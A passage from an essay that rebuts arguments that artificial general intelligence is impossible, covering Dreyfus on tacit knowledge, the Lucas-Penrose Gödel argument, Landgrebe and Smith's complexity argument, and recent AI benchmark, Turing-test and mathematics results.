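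Dreyfus also anticipated the appeal to learning. He wrote that the only way to make a computer understand language was to program it to learn about the world, but he doubted that this would solve the problem. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child could take the word to mean the colour, the shape, the size or the kind of object. Dreyfus took this example from Ludwig Wittgenstein and concluded that the child can learn the word only by already sharing some of the teacher's goals and activities.

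That difficulty is serious for a single lesson but smaller for a learner with millions of examples, in which "brown" turns up beside bears, bread and shoes but rarely as an answer to "how big?". The child's shared life with the teacher may well explain much of why language models learn so inefficiently compared with children, but inefficiency does not make learning impossible.

Denning's example of the violinist shows the same gap in the argument. He says a virtuoso "cannot describe to an acolyte" how to produce beautiful music. That is true, but acolytes do sometimes become virtuosos by listening, copying, playing badly and correcting themselves. A skill can therefore be passed on without being put into words.

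Denning also concedes that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own, which people will not be able to read. He means this as a warning, but it undermines his representation problem, because a network's weights physically encode something that nobody has articulated. His remaining claim is that machine tacit knowledge will always differ in kind from ours, but that need not make a machine worse at the task.

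By 1992 Dreyfus had conceded that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes that he thought expertise required. Michael Sharkey of the University of Wisconsin-Platteville, who dislikes the idea that intelligence is a matter of electrical events, complains that Dreyfus became far too receptive to this kind of AI.

### Sarcasm on both accounts

Suppose an office's computers fail, and six hours later an employee writes to the technician: "Great job, only six hours this time." Most colleagues would read this as sarcasm.

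Denning uses sarcasm as an example of something that depends on context. A programmer might try the rule that praise for a bad event is sarcastic. But if the last failure took three days to repair, the praise may be sincere. The programmer could add a rule about earlier failures but would then need more rules for employees who are always polite, friends who tease each other, and a technician just back from sick leave. Denning calls this pattern "endless and fractal", since each context rests on earlier ones. He had already written in Communications of the ACM that machines cannot read the context in which people use them.

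A language model does not need the list, because its training text contains huge numbers of barbed compliments, often followed by replies that show how somebody took them, such as an apology, a retort or a laughing face. To predict those replies, the network has to become sensitive to whatever in the earlier text influenced them. That may be the word "only", a complaint from two days before, or some combination that no linguist has described. Given the office's earlier emails, the model has much of the context that a colleague would use.

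The model does not have the employee's tone of voice, or the look that two people exchanged at lunch. A new human colleague would lack those too and would sometimes misread the message, so an occasional mistake does not show that the ability is missing. The sceptic can still say that the model has never felt hurt by a sarcastic remark, and this is probably right. That is relevant to whether the model's intelligence is human-like, but it doesn't stop the model from warning the technician that the message was not a compliment.

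### A body and a life among people

Sceptics can accept all this about learning and still say that machines learn from the wrong things. *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, argued that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and an upbringing in society more or less like ours. Fjelland makes the same point with his phrase about not being in the world. This argument replaces the premise about written knowledge with a new one, that a machine can acquire tacit knowledge only by living roughly as people do.

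This premise is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It rules out AGI in a machine that only reads, but not in a robot that grows up among people. Dreyfus seems to have accepted this, since he objected to the research programme of his day and did not think AI fundamentally impossible. Fjelland's claim that AGI is impossible in principle would need a further argument that no machine could ever have such a life.

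The premise is also less convincing if a machine only has to perform as well as a person than if it has to be like one. People learn a great deal from others rather than from their own experience. Someone blind from birth can learn that blood and ripe tomatoes are red and that a red light means stop, and can use the word "red" correctly in almost any conversation. A sceptic can fairly answer that this person has four other senses and a lifetime of human company, whereas a language model has neither. So the example shows that one kind of experience can be missing without much harm, but not how many kinds can be missing at once.

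Dreyfus's deeper argument was that people pick out what is relevant because they want something, often before they know exactly what, whereas a computer wants nothing. But people who work for others often judge relevance by someone else's needs. A divorce lawyer looks for the facts that matter to the client, and need not be getting divorced. The lawyer can, however, draw on human experience to guess what the client wants. Whether text can replace that experience is partly an empirical question, and tests of simple tasks give some evidence.

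### Easy questions that machines get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, deliberately looked for weak spots by keeping only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

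The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. A stricter score measures how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and symbols | All 16 correct, vision |
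| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

People also get some of these questions wrong. Volunteers without calculators or other aids tried one variant from each group, once, and got 90.8% right, even though the researchers had dropped every group in which more than one of the four volunteers got the tested variant wrong. On a single try, the best models therefore did better than people on a test of what people find easy. Nobody measured how consistent people are, but if their mistakes were independent, a 90.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, since the same calculation predicts 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which managed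 92.4%. Still, people would presumably also lose some points if they had to get all 16 answers right.

Sarcasm falls under implied meaning, a category with only 12 questions, which is too few to conclude much from. In the broader reasoning and language group, the best models got all 16 answers right 88.9% of the time.

The pattern of mistakes supports Dreyfus more than the totals do. About 73% of wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning helped a lot with symbols but hardly at all with pictures: Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This roughly fits Dreyfus's distinction between counting out and seeing at a glance. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed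 the detail that the researchers had changed. Dreyfus would have called that a failure to tell the essential from the accidental.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models in vision. It set 85 problems that require careful looking, and people solved 96.1% of them. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6%. None of the models correctly answered any of the items that involved counting tangled loops, all of which people got right.

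Newer models have since replaced those six, and their scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that machine vision is improving quickly. The consistency score for vision rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Claude Fable 5.2, both released after the researchers had finished collecting questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. If machines faced a permanent barrier, their scores should not rise this fast, and these models improved without having a body or a childhood.

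### Driving and tying knots

Physical skills such as driving are a harder test. Experienced drivers use know-how to respond to a hesitant cyclist, without consulting any rule. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried members of the public around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Its cars learned part of this skill from recorded driving, but they also depend on detailed maps and on remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. They therefore show that a machine can acquire much of a driver's know-how in a prepared area, but not yet that it can drive wherever a person could.

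Machines have further to go with manual skills. "Right over left, then left over right" is a correct rule for a reef knot, but it leaves out how firmly to hold the first crossing while making the second, which most people learn by feel. Robots can learn some of this in a similar way. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a pair of robot arms to tie shoelaces without having to write down how hard to pull. They steered the arms through the task thousands of times and trained a neural network on the recordings.

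This method needs thousands of demonstrations. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoe or tightening a pipe. Of all the items on Denning's list, performance skills are where machines have the most left to learn. This is probably because examples are scarce, but robots that do useful work would produce more of them every day.

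## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Dreyfus used examples to argue that people do not think by following rules. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas believed that mathematics could prove it. His paper *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) used a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a stronger version of the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

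### The unprovable sentence

A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed in his first incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

Gödel showed how to build such a statement:

1. Turn formulas into numbers. Give each symbol a code, say 6 for "0" and 5 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 has the codes 6, 5, 6 and becomes 2<sup>6</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>6</sup> = 243,000,000. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too.
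2. Turn provability into arithmetic. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the number of a proof of formula x" is a relation between two numbers, like "y is a multiple of x" but much more complicated.
3. Make a formula refer to itself. Take the formula "Write the number ___ into the blank of the formula with that number, and the result has no proof." This formula has a number of its own. Writing that number into the blank produces a sentence, G, which says that a certain sentence has no proof, and that sentence is G.

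Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm by calculation that it was a proof of G. It would then have proved that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent system cannot prove both G and its negation, so it has no proof of G. G is the statement that the system has no such proof, so G is true.

The reasoning works only if the system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

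### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasoned as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for any such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
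5. Therefore the mind is not a machine.

An engineer could give the machine its Gödel sentence as an axiom, but Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences for ever does not help, because the enlarged system still has one it cannot prove.

Lucas's conclusion leaves room for AGI on most definitions, because a system could fail to recognise one peculiar sentence as true and still qualify. Lucas accepted that a machine might one day outdo people in nearly every respect and still have "this one weakness". He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might come to have "a mind of its own" and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would have called it a mind and not a machine, but most other people would call it an AGI. This second concession does not cover today's AI systems, because they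 run on digital computers, which are machines in Lucas's sense.

### Penrose's stronger version

Penrose's first book relied on a related result by Alan Turing. The result can be explained with a hypothetical program, the checker, which examines other programs and labels one "never stops" only when this is true. An engineer can use the checker to build a program that stops if, and only if, the checker labels it "never stops". If the checker did so, the program would stop and the label would be false. The checker therefore never applies the label, and the program runs for ever. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that this program never stops, but the checker cannot label it correctly.

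Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that they could know to be sound. A sound algorithm never produces a false conclusion. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) agreed but saw no threat to AI, because mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

A second argument, late in *Shadows of the Mind*, tries to exclude that possibility. Penrose (1996) complained that of nine commentators only Chalmers had addressed it. In outline it runs:

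1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof open to a mathematician, who can then say "I am F".
2. Methods of mathematical proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". The axiom is true on this supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But the mathematician has just worked out that the sentence is true, using only F and the supposition "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. So F′ can prove it.
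6. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F. The same goes for every other formal system, and therefore the mind is not a machine.

Penrose infers that the brain must exploit some undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

### Is a machine a consistent formal system?

Turing (1950) had replied to this kind of argument 11 years before Lucas published it, pointing out that nobody had proved the human mind free of the same limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. Lucas answered that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not superior to them, and that one difference is enough to show this.

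Another part of Turing's paper is a stronger objection to Lucas's first premise. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which it works perfectly but reaches a false conclusion, perhaps by generalising from too few cases. Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves, but compared this to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that a truly inconsistent system would assert anything, which people do not do.

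But a program can contradict itself without malfunctioning and without asserting everything. Language models do this often. Their chips follow exact rules of arithmetic, not rules for inferring one statement from another. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* applies the same idea to people, suggesting that someone's intuitive grasp of a Gödel sentence could come from a computation whose steps look nothing like a proof of it.

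In his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) noted that mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved. A program that simulated them would have to do so too, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind. Lucas had insisted that the argument still applies to a fallible machine that corrects itself. Logicians can construct a sentence like Gödel's about the opinions such a machine finally settles on, but to see that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that all those opinions are correct.

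### What can a person see?

Lucas's third premise has the same difficulty. Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To go further than the machine, the person must know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that the systems in textbooks are consistent, but if a system captured all human reasoning, they would have to know that their own reasoning was consistent.

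Lucas argued that people can assert their own consistency, because a mind can use informal arguments from outside a system and because people have to assume they are consistent if they are to think at all. But that assumption may be false even if people need it. Lucas himself recalled that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contain contradictions. A machine could also assume its own consistency without proving it.

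Putnam accused Lucas of confusing the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the immensely complicated formula that Gödel's construction would produce from a full description of those methods. Someone could be sure of the claim without knowing whether the formula was true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that Lucas had shown at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does but people cannot understand its description. Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (1968) that he was offering "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism". His opponent must first specify a machine, and Lucas will then find its Gödel sentence, with help from other mathematicians and computers if necessary.

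The argument works against an opponent who names a system that people can recognise as consistent, but not against someone who says only that the mind is some machine or other. That is all a believer in AGI needs to claim, and many do not need even that, since a machine could match people while working quite differently.

People have the same kind of limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though everyone else can assert it consistently. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

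### Penrose's rejoinders

Penrose's second argument assumes that mathematicians know their own methods are sound, though it does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. Chalmers, developing a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself.

A reasoner who is certain of having only true beliefs will form a false one when it considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If the reasoner believed the sentence, the sentence would be false. The reasoner can work this out and, being certain of having no false beliefs, concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But this conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoner now believes it, which makes it false. In symbols, the sentence is a G for which G ↔ ¬B(G), where B means "I believe". The argument applies whether or not the reasoner is a computer. So the contradiction in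 Penrose's argument may come from the claim to know one's own soundness, and it would then be no evidence against the supposition that the mathematician is F.

Penrose answered that a reasoner can avoid this paradox by claiming only that particular programs never stop, which rules out sentences such as "I do not believe this sentence". He described a believer that accepts all the true claims of this kind and no others. This example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, but no mathematician is always right about which programs never stop, as Penrose's believer is.

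Penrose replied that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. Putnam objected that Penrose was therefore describing an idealised mathematician rather than an actual one.

An AGI has to match only actual mathematicians, not the ideal they strive for. Penrose conceded that it might "seem not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be entirely computational even if that ideal is not, though he could not see how they would then come to approximate it.

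Penrose also rejected the idea that people might run on an algorithm too complicated to understand. He argued that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm fit for advanced set theory, which was of no use to early humans, and must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is plausible, but a general capacity could be computational too. He also argued that AI researchers would at least know the procedures they used to build a machine, so its reasoning could not be unknowable. Putnam thought that Penrose had overlooked programs that people can write down but cannot understand, and imagined one the size of the New York telephone book. Large neural networks are now programs like this. Developers know how they trained a network and can copy every weight, but cannot tell from this whether all its conclusions will be true.

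Solomon Feferman, a logician who edited Gödel's works, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) he thought that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He listed several technical errors, which he did not consider fatal. He also recalled that Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the incompleteness theorems do not rule it out. Anyone who argues for the first therefore needs another reason to believe that people could in principle solve every such problem.

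### The infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth offered what he called a proof that AGI is impossible. His "infinite choice barrier" is the claim that, in a sufficiently rich, infinite space of decisions, every algorithm will face some problem on which its answer is worse than the best one by at least a given margin. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can determine for every program whether what that program computes has a particular property.

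Rice's theorem does not support that step, because it limits what anyone can check about programs in general, not what a particular program can do. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether that program adds correctly, but pocket calculators still add correctly.

Even if the barrier were real, it would prevent AGI only if people could get past it. Schlereth says that people decide questions that no algorithm can settle, "and may still be wrong". But a machine can also pick an answer without proof and risk being wrong. He also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot invent a concept from outside it, so an AI trained only on Newton's physics could never arrive at relativity. Einstein, however, needed only new combinations of ordinary letters and mathematical signs to explain relativity.

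Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, treat theorems like Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's as limits on certainty, which rule out a 100% guarantee that an AI system is secure. They assume that a computer can produce intelligent, goal-achieving behaviour.

### What AI has done in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

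People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

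*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Before that, the most resolved in a single year was four.

None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose on their own terms. The Riemann hypothesis is the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about, since it is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for an exception to an inequality, never stops. But Lean is a formal system, and given unlimited time, a blind search through all possible Lean proofs would have reached this one. Lucas and Penrose claim that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, and they never denied that machines can prove the theorems of a formal system. No list of successes could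 include a machine's proof of its own Gödel sentence, because a sentence that the machine had proved would not be its Gödel sentence.

People also still vouch for the consistency of Lean itself, which Lean cannot prove. Lucas thought only minds could make this sort of judgement. But mathematicians trust Lean because its rules look right and nobody has derived a contradiction from them, and a machine could give the same reasons.

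The proofs do undermine a practical conclusion that people drew from the argument, that machines could not do creative mathematics. Penrose said in 1996 that his reasoning disproved the premise that AI could lead to "an intelligent mathematics-performing robot", and he doubted that a computer could ever sustain "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Feferman wrote that "there is no formula for mathematical success" and that mathematicians rely on an understanding that machines cannot share. Claude and OpenAI's model found these proofs even if they lack that understanding.

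There is evidence that the machines did more than search faster than people can. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

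The understanding might instead have come from people. Penrose made this point about a computer that stores correct answers, since the programmer has to work them out first. But nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store. Alpöge's guidance does make this proof weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a machine can do alone. Both models also learned from human mathematics, as human mathematicians do. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that their "original work" had not grown from a seed that teaching had planted.

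People contributed much more to two other projects, in which AI agents translated existing proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher. The company Axiom Math directed agents that took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. These projects are weaker evidence of creativity, because people had already found the arguments. But Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that the work exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor. Penrose regarded the ability to recognise and correct such errors as a sign that mathematicians are in touch with something beyond computation.

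In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems. They argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Penrose may still be right that machines do not understand mathematics as people do, which would make their intelligence less human-like without affecting the validity of their proofs.

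## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Like Lucas and Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is impossible in principle, but they argue from the limits of mathematical modelling rather than from a theorem about what machines can prove. A computer can only run programs, and Landgrebe and Smith regard every program as an applied mathematical model. They think nobody can produce an adequate model of a human mind.

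Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book first published in 2022, presents the argument roughly as follows:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Such software needs a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
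4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but they call it a logic system because equations can predict what it will do. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), lists seven features that their book attributes to complex systems. For example, complex systems draw energy from outside and so do not settle down, and small differences at the start can lead to very different results. Living things have all seven features, and Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

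The book calls something technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it. Its example is controlled fusion with a positive energy output, which NIF achieved in December 2022, counting only the energy that reached the target as input. The book claims that AGI is mathematically impossible, which no new technology could change.

### A gamble that ruins most of its players

Part of the case against modelling minds depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories. Someone who tosses a coin a thousand times gets heads about half the time, and so do a thousand people who toss a coin once each. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time:

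lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the long-run average in one history, and the right side is the average over all histories. The two can differ in a non-ergodic process.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

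If everyone starts with $100, the two figures soon separate:

| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth after equal wins and losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 20 | $265 | $35 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money. Anyone who looked only at the average would recommend the gamble, but most people who took it would lose almost everything.

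### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning makes a similar mistake. Training adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ loss(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's answer to example i, y<sub>i</sub> is the right answer, and the loss measures how far apart they are. Developers want the error to stay low on cases outside the training data. Statistical theory gives them reason to expect this if the new cases come from the same distribution (the same pattern of probabilities) as the training examples.

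Landgrebe and Smith gave the example in 2019 of a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have already sorted and starts to make mistakes if spammers change their methods. They argue that human life always poses this problem because it is non-ergodic. The data a system handles in use will therefore never have the same distribution as its training data, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in use.

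Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but the gamble does not show that the distribution must change. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds never change, so anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could learn them and work out what happens to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model or learn from, and they also need the claim that human life is too irregular.

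The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail. Doctors who trained before 2020 had no guarantee that their knowledge would help patients with Covid-19, but much of it did. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and they accept that people have it. But people also have only the past to learn from. The formula for training error doesn't explain why a brain can manage without a guarantee and a computer cannot.

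### Two objections from theory

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first relies on universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians proved in 1989. According to these theorems, a large enough neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can imitate it.

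Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it. They add that the world keeps producing inputs outside any fixed region, and that human behaviour may not follow a stable function.

Their point about training is correct, and it means that the theorems cannot prove AGI possible. The claim about stable functions is less convincing. In an example from their 2019 paper, Mary says something that reminds Jack of an earlier remark in their conversation and of a private experience. His reply makes sense to him but surprises her. Yet it looks erratic only to someone who doesn't know about the experience, so there may still be a stable function whose inputs include Jack's memories. A machine in Jack's place would not need those memories anyway, because it would only have to reply sensibly, not predict Jack's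 reply.

The second objection uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary computer cannot meet his standard of perfect simulation for quantum systems. If the brain is a finite physical system, a universal quantum computer could simulate it.

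Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is only a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean describing about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all that. This is a good argument against trying to build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to do so.

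They also argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment. But a person also has only one history and cannot predict the world. If the simulation coped with its surroundings as well as the original brain did, it would be as intelligent as a person.

### What kind of "cannot" is it?

Rapaport divides the argument's fourth premise into two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no such method is possible. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but support it only with evidence for the Epistemic Cannot. He thinks their argument shows at most a practical limit of today's mathematics.

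A proof that something is logically impossible usually derives a contradiction from the assumption that it exists. Turing's result about programs that never stop is an example. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result to explain what they mean by mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport points out that they give no comparable proof for AGI.

Their book does give reasons to doubt that new mathematics will help. It says the advance would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, and that even great physicists can be wrong about what later generations will discover. He also rejects the book's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine, because known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law rules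 out AGI.

Rapaport's other main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They write, for instance, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people. He adds that models may even have to leave things out, since anyone who tried to take in every detail of the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

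This criticism is fair about cars but less so about the book as a whole. As Simon notes, the book's definition of an "adequate" model allows approximations if the errors do not matter for the purpose. The difficulty of modelling a brain exactly therefore does not settle how good an approximation general intelligence needs.

### Does anyone need to model a brain?

The weakest premise is that engineers must emulate the human brain. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. AI researchers may be able to produce intelligence without copying neurons, just as aircraft designers achieved flight without copying feathers.

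Simon makes a related distinction between copying a particular brain and producing something of the same type. Meteorologists cannot predict which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, a program might have human-level intelligence even if it could not predict what any person would do next. Simon also compares such a program to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music.

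Developers built language models by a different route, training them on text without needing a model of the brain that had produced it. Landgrebe and Smith call these systems partial models, which capture mostly correct syntax but not the whole of human cognition. They could therefore replace the premise about brains with the claim that a machine needs an adequate model of intelligent behaviour, however it gets one. That premise would be better, but the argument would then depend much more on what trained systems can do.

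Sceptics could also say that any AGI, however it worked internally, would have to cope with a world full of complex systems. Simon answers that people do not master such systems either. Someone who is unsure about the weather packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and people offend their friends by accident. People therefore don't cope in the sense of controlling complex systems as well as a perfect model would allow. They muddle through, and nobody has shown that a computer couldn't do that too.

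### Can machines hold a conversation?

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 argument that machines cannot master dialogue rests on three obstacles:

- No known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough training data.
- Much of what people mean is not in their words.

In "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died", "them" could mean the fish or the people fishing. A listener who knew about the trip would probably know which.

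The chatbots of the time supported their pessimism, often giving bland answers such as "I don't know" and losing track of the conversation. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly in one test. A typical question was which US state is the largest by land area.

Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying to earn a higher score, could not produce convincing dialogue. They thought a conversation, unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, offered nothing to score automatically. Developers have since found a way to score conversation. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the score.

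Jones and Bergen (2025) tested the newer systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. With the same instruction, they chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

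GPT-4o without such a persona got 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test evidently measures how human a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test and whether passing would show intelligence.

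A short time limit may make it easier for a machine to pass as human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports an experiment without a time limit in which participants took more than five minutes to decide, and only one mistook the language model for a person. However, the model was apparently GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5.

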